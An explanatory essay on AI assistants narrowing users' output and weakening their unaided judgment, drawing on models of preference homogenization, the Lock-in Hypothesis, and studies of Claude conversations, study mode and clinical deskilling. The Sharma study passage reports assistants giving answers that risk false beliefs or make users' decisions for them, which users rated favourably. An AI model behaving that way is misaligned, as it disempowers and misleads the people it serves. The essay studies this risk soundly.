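People with the most unusual tastes don't end up with the worst-fitting emails, because they make the effort to correct them. Someone who wants 140 words typically ends up about 12 words off after correcting the email, while someone who wants 117 accepts one that is 17 words too short.

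Time pressure raises λ and makes more people accept the default. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does GenAI Impose a Creativity Tax?* uses the example of a software team to warn that too much focus on deadlines may encourage employees to settle for generic output.

In the model, a company could also shift its users' output without noticing. If the default email length rises from 100 words to 102, people who like longer emails benefit and people who like shorter ones lose out. The two effects almost cancel, so average satisfaction hardly changes, but everyone who accepts the default now writes 102 words.

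Castro and colleagues assume that users know exactly what they want and that their tastes never change. In their model, narrowing therefore occurs only in work done with the assistant, and would end if the assistant were gone. They acknowledge that the narrowing could be worse if exposure to AI output also changed people's preferences.

### When new models learn from the result

Castro and colleagues then train each new assistant on the previous round's output. The second assistant has seen fewer long emails than the first, so it pulls the person who wants 140 words more strongly toward 100. That person must either explain more about what they want or accept an email that fits it less well, and the third assistant learns from the result.

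Whether all output eventually becomes identical depends on the people with the most unusual preferences. It does if every preference lies within some fixed distance of the average. If there is no such limit, some people always find the default so unsuitable that they keep correcting it. Output then never becomes completely uniform in a finite number of rounds, although its variance may still shrink toward zero.

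Adding a little unusual human work to training can keep a model's output more varied than adding a lot of ordinary work. In one simulation, preferences had a variance of 1. The output kept a variance of 0.57 when each round of training included work from the most unusual 1% of people, compared with only 0.05 when it included work from the most typical 50%.

People who can work without the assistant also protect variety. As the output narrows, those with unusual tastes give up on the assistant and do the work themselves, and the next assistant learns from what they make. But Castro and colleagues point out that if these people's skills decline, working alone becomes harder and homogenization gets worse. A loss of unaided ability in relatively few people could therefore narrow what the assistant offers everyone else.

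The simulated training is harsher than real training needs to be, because in the basic version each assistant learns only from the latest output. Castro and colleagues cite research finding that models avoid this kind of collapse when machine-written text is added to the original human text instead of replacing it.

### Evidence for a loop between users and models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that such a loop could also affect what people believe. In its model, an assistant learns from its users' opinions and repeats a blend of them back. Each user becomes more confident because they treat the reply as independent evidence, although it partly contains their own view. The assistant then learns from that added confidence.

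The outcome depends on how much the assistant and its users trust each other, where a trust of 1 means giving someone else's view as much weight as one's own. The group settles on a false belief if the number of users times the assistant's trust in each user times each user's trust in the assistant is more than 1. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. Trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, so a group with millions of users won't necessarily settle on a false belief.

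Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that could see all their opinions. On each of four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the simulated people never saw new evidence, so the result shows only that such a feedback loop is possible.

For real data, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT's models for a year. They measured the diversity of the ideas in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. Diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

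The better evidence comes from three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward each time. Among the most active 1% of users, a higher number of updates so far was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two.

These results are consistent with a loop but don't establish one, because nobody showed that the newer versions had learned from the users' earlier messages. An update can change a model's abilities, tone and refusals at once, and any of these could change what people ask about. With only three dates, unrelated events around the same time might also explain the drops. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

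The messages are also a poor measure of what people think on their own. Someone who finds a chatbot good at one task may ask it about little else but still have as many ideas as before.

Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized experiments, which chatbot companies are well placed to run. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. To test the whole loop, though, a company would also have to train one version of a model with recent user data and another without it, then randomly assign people to the two.

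### Rewarding what users can do later

A rating given right after an answer can't reflect how well the user will judge alone a month later. Suppose users rate one version of a tool that suggests chords 4.6 out of 5 and another 4.2, but users of the second version later choose better chords by themselves. Training on those ratings would favor the first version, however large the later difference is.

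Sharma and colleagues found signs that people prefer answers that leave them less in charge. In ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, users gave a larger share of thumbs-up to conversations that risked giving them false beliefs, or in which the AI made moral judgments or personal decisions for them, than to conversations overall. The exceptions were conversations with signs that users had already acted against their own values, often with regret, which were rated positively far less often. People can mark down harm they have noticed, but they may not notice a gradual loss of skill when they give the rating.

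Users choose which conversations to rate, and the study can't show how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which seemed less of a problem than the raw ratings. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite problematic answers and had the model choose among up to 32 responses to each. Choosing from more responses didn't much change how common those answers were. Training on the model's choices might not increase dependence, but it wouldn't reliably reduce it.

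To reward an assistant for its users' later judgment, a company would have to measure that judgment. It could randomly assign some consenting users to a version that gives less help, have everyone do occasional tasks unaided, and test both groups a few weeks later with the assistant off. With about 6,300 people per group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations. Few universities could run a test of that size, but it would involve only a small share of users for a chatbot with millions of them.

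Because users were assigned to versions of the assistant at random, a company could use the delayed scores to find which version left people better at judging, and choose between versions on that basis. It couldn't tell from the scores which of a user's hundreds of conversations had helped, so to reward individual answers it would need another model that predicts later scores from conversations. It would have to keep checking those predictions against new tests, because training tends to produce answers that a reward model overrates.

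People who dislike getting less help may leave before the test. If the weakest users leave, the version with less help will look better than it is, so the company should try to test everyone it originally assigned to a version. It also needs to compare users' unaided work with one another's, because every user could score highly with the same good answer, and individual scores would not show that the group's range of answers had narrowed.

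### What laboratories aim for and measure

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, allows reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. The standard is sensible, but people can't easily reflect on a loss of skill that nobody has measured.

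The document also says that a person who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, and it tells Claude to think of its answers as policies by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. If they all asked for a story, a good policy would have to include variety, or they would get much the same plot. These are aims, and only tests can show how well training achieves them.

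Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, measured three related risks in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases of each appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

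The low figure for software is weak evidence about whether programmers are losing skills. The study counts a lost skill as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't count if one has GPS. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow changes in a person over time. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with an assistant learned less about a new library than those without one, and a conversation in which that happened could look harmless.

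OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that uses guiding questions, hints and quizzes instead of just giving answers. At launch, OpenAI produced this behavior by adding written instructions to the ordinary model, which it said could make the behavior inconsistent. The company planned to train the behavior into its main models once it had learned what worked. Students have to select study mode and can turn it off at any point in a conversation, so ChatGPT still gives quick answers by default.

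In the first results, students who used study mode did better than those using traditional methods in microeconomics but not in neuroscience, according to Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*. OpenAI then developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group to follow learners over time and, in OpenAI's words, "not just on a final exam". The Durham page expresses skepticism about a company inventing a new measure for its own product. That is a reason for outsiders to run the tests too, but a single exam can miss slow changes.

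Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reports that OpenAI's suite tracks persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, and that no long-term studies had yet shown how generative AI affects learning. OpenAI has also started a Learning Lab for longer-term research on cause and effect. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* quotes the company as saying some answers may take years. The most important detail for judging unaided ability will be whether students take any of the tests without ChatGPT.

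### People who check AI output

People whose job is to check an AI's work need to keep the skill to do that work themselves, even though the AI is supposed to do it for them. The 2025 colonoscopy study that Yao cites gives reason to worry that they may lose it, because after hospitals introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths about a fifth less often. Doctors can't rely on the AI to catch everything they miss.

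The study compared the periods before and after the AI became available, without a group of doctors who never had it. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the periods, and so may the kinds of cases done without AI. The study also measured how well doctors searched alone, not how well they notice the AI's mistakes. A loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't establish it.

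The people who rate answers for AI training may use assistants every day themselves. If they come to prefer the usual phrasing and structure simply because it is familiar, their ratings will favor it, and the next model will produce more of it. This is speculative, but companies could test it by having raters with little experience of AI score some of the same answers.

Employers can watch for a decline by having checkers judge a random share of cases before seeing the AI's output, which tests whether they can still find problems alone. Employers can also plant known errors in the AI's output for some of the other cases to test whether checkers catch its mistakes. With stored images such as X-rays, the AI can still examine every case after the doctor has recorded an opinion, so patients don't lose its help.
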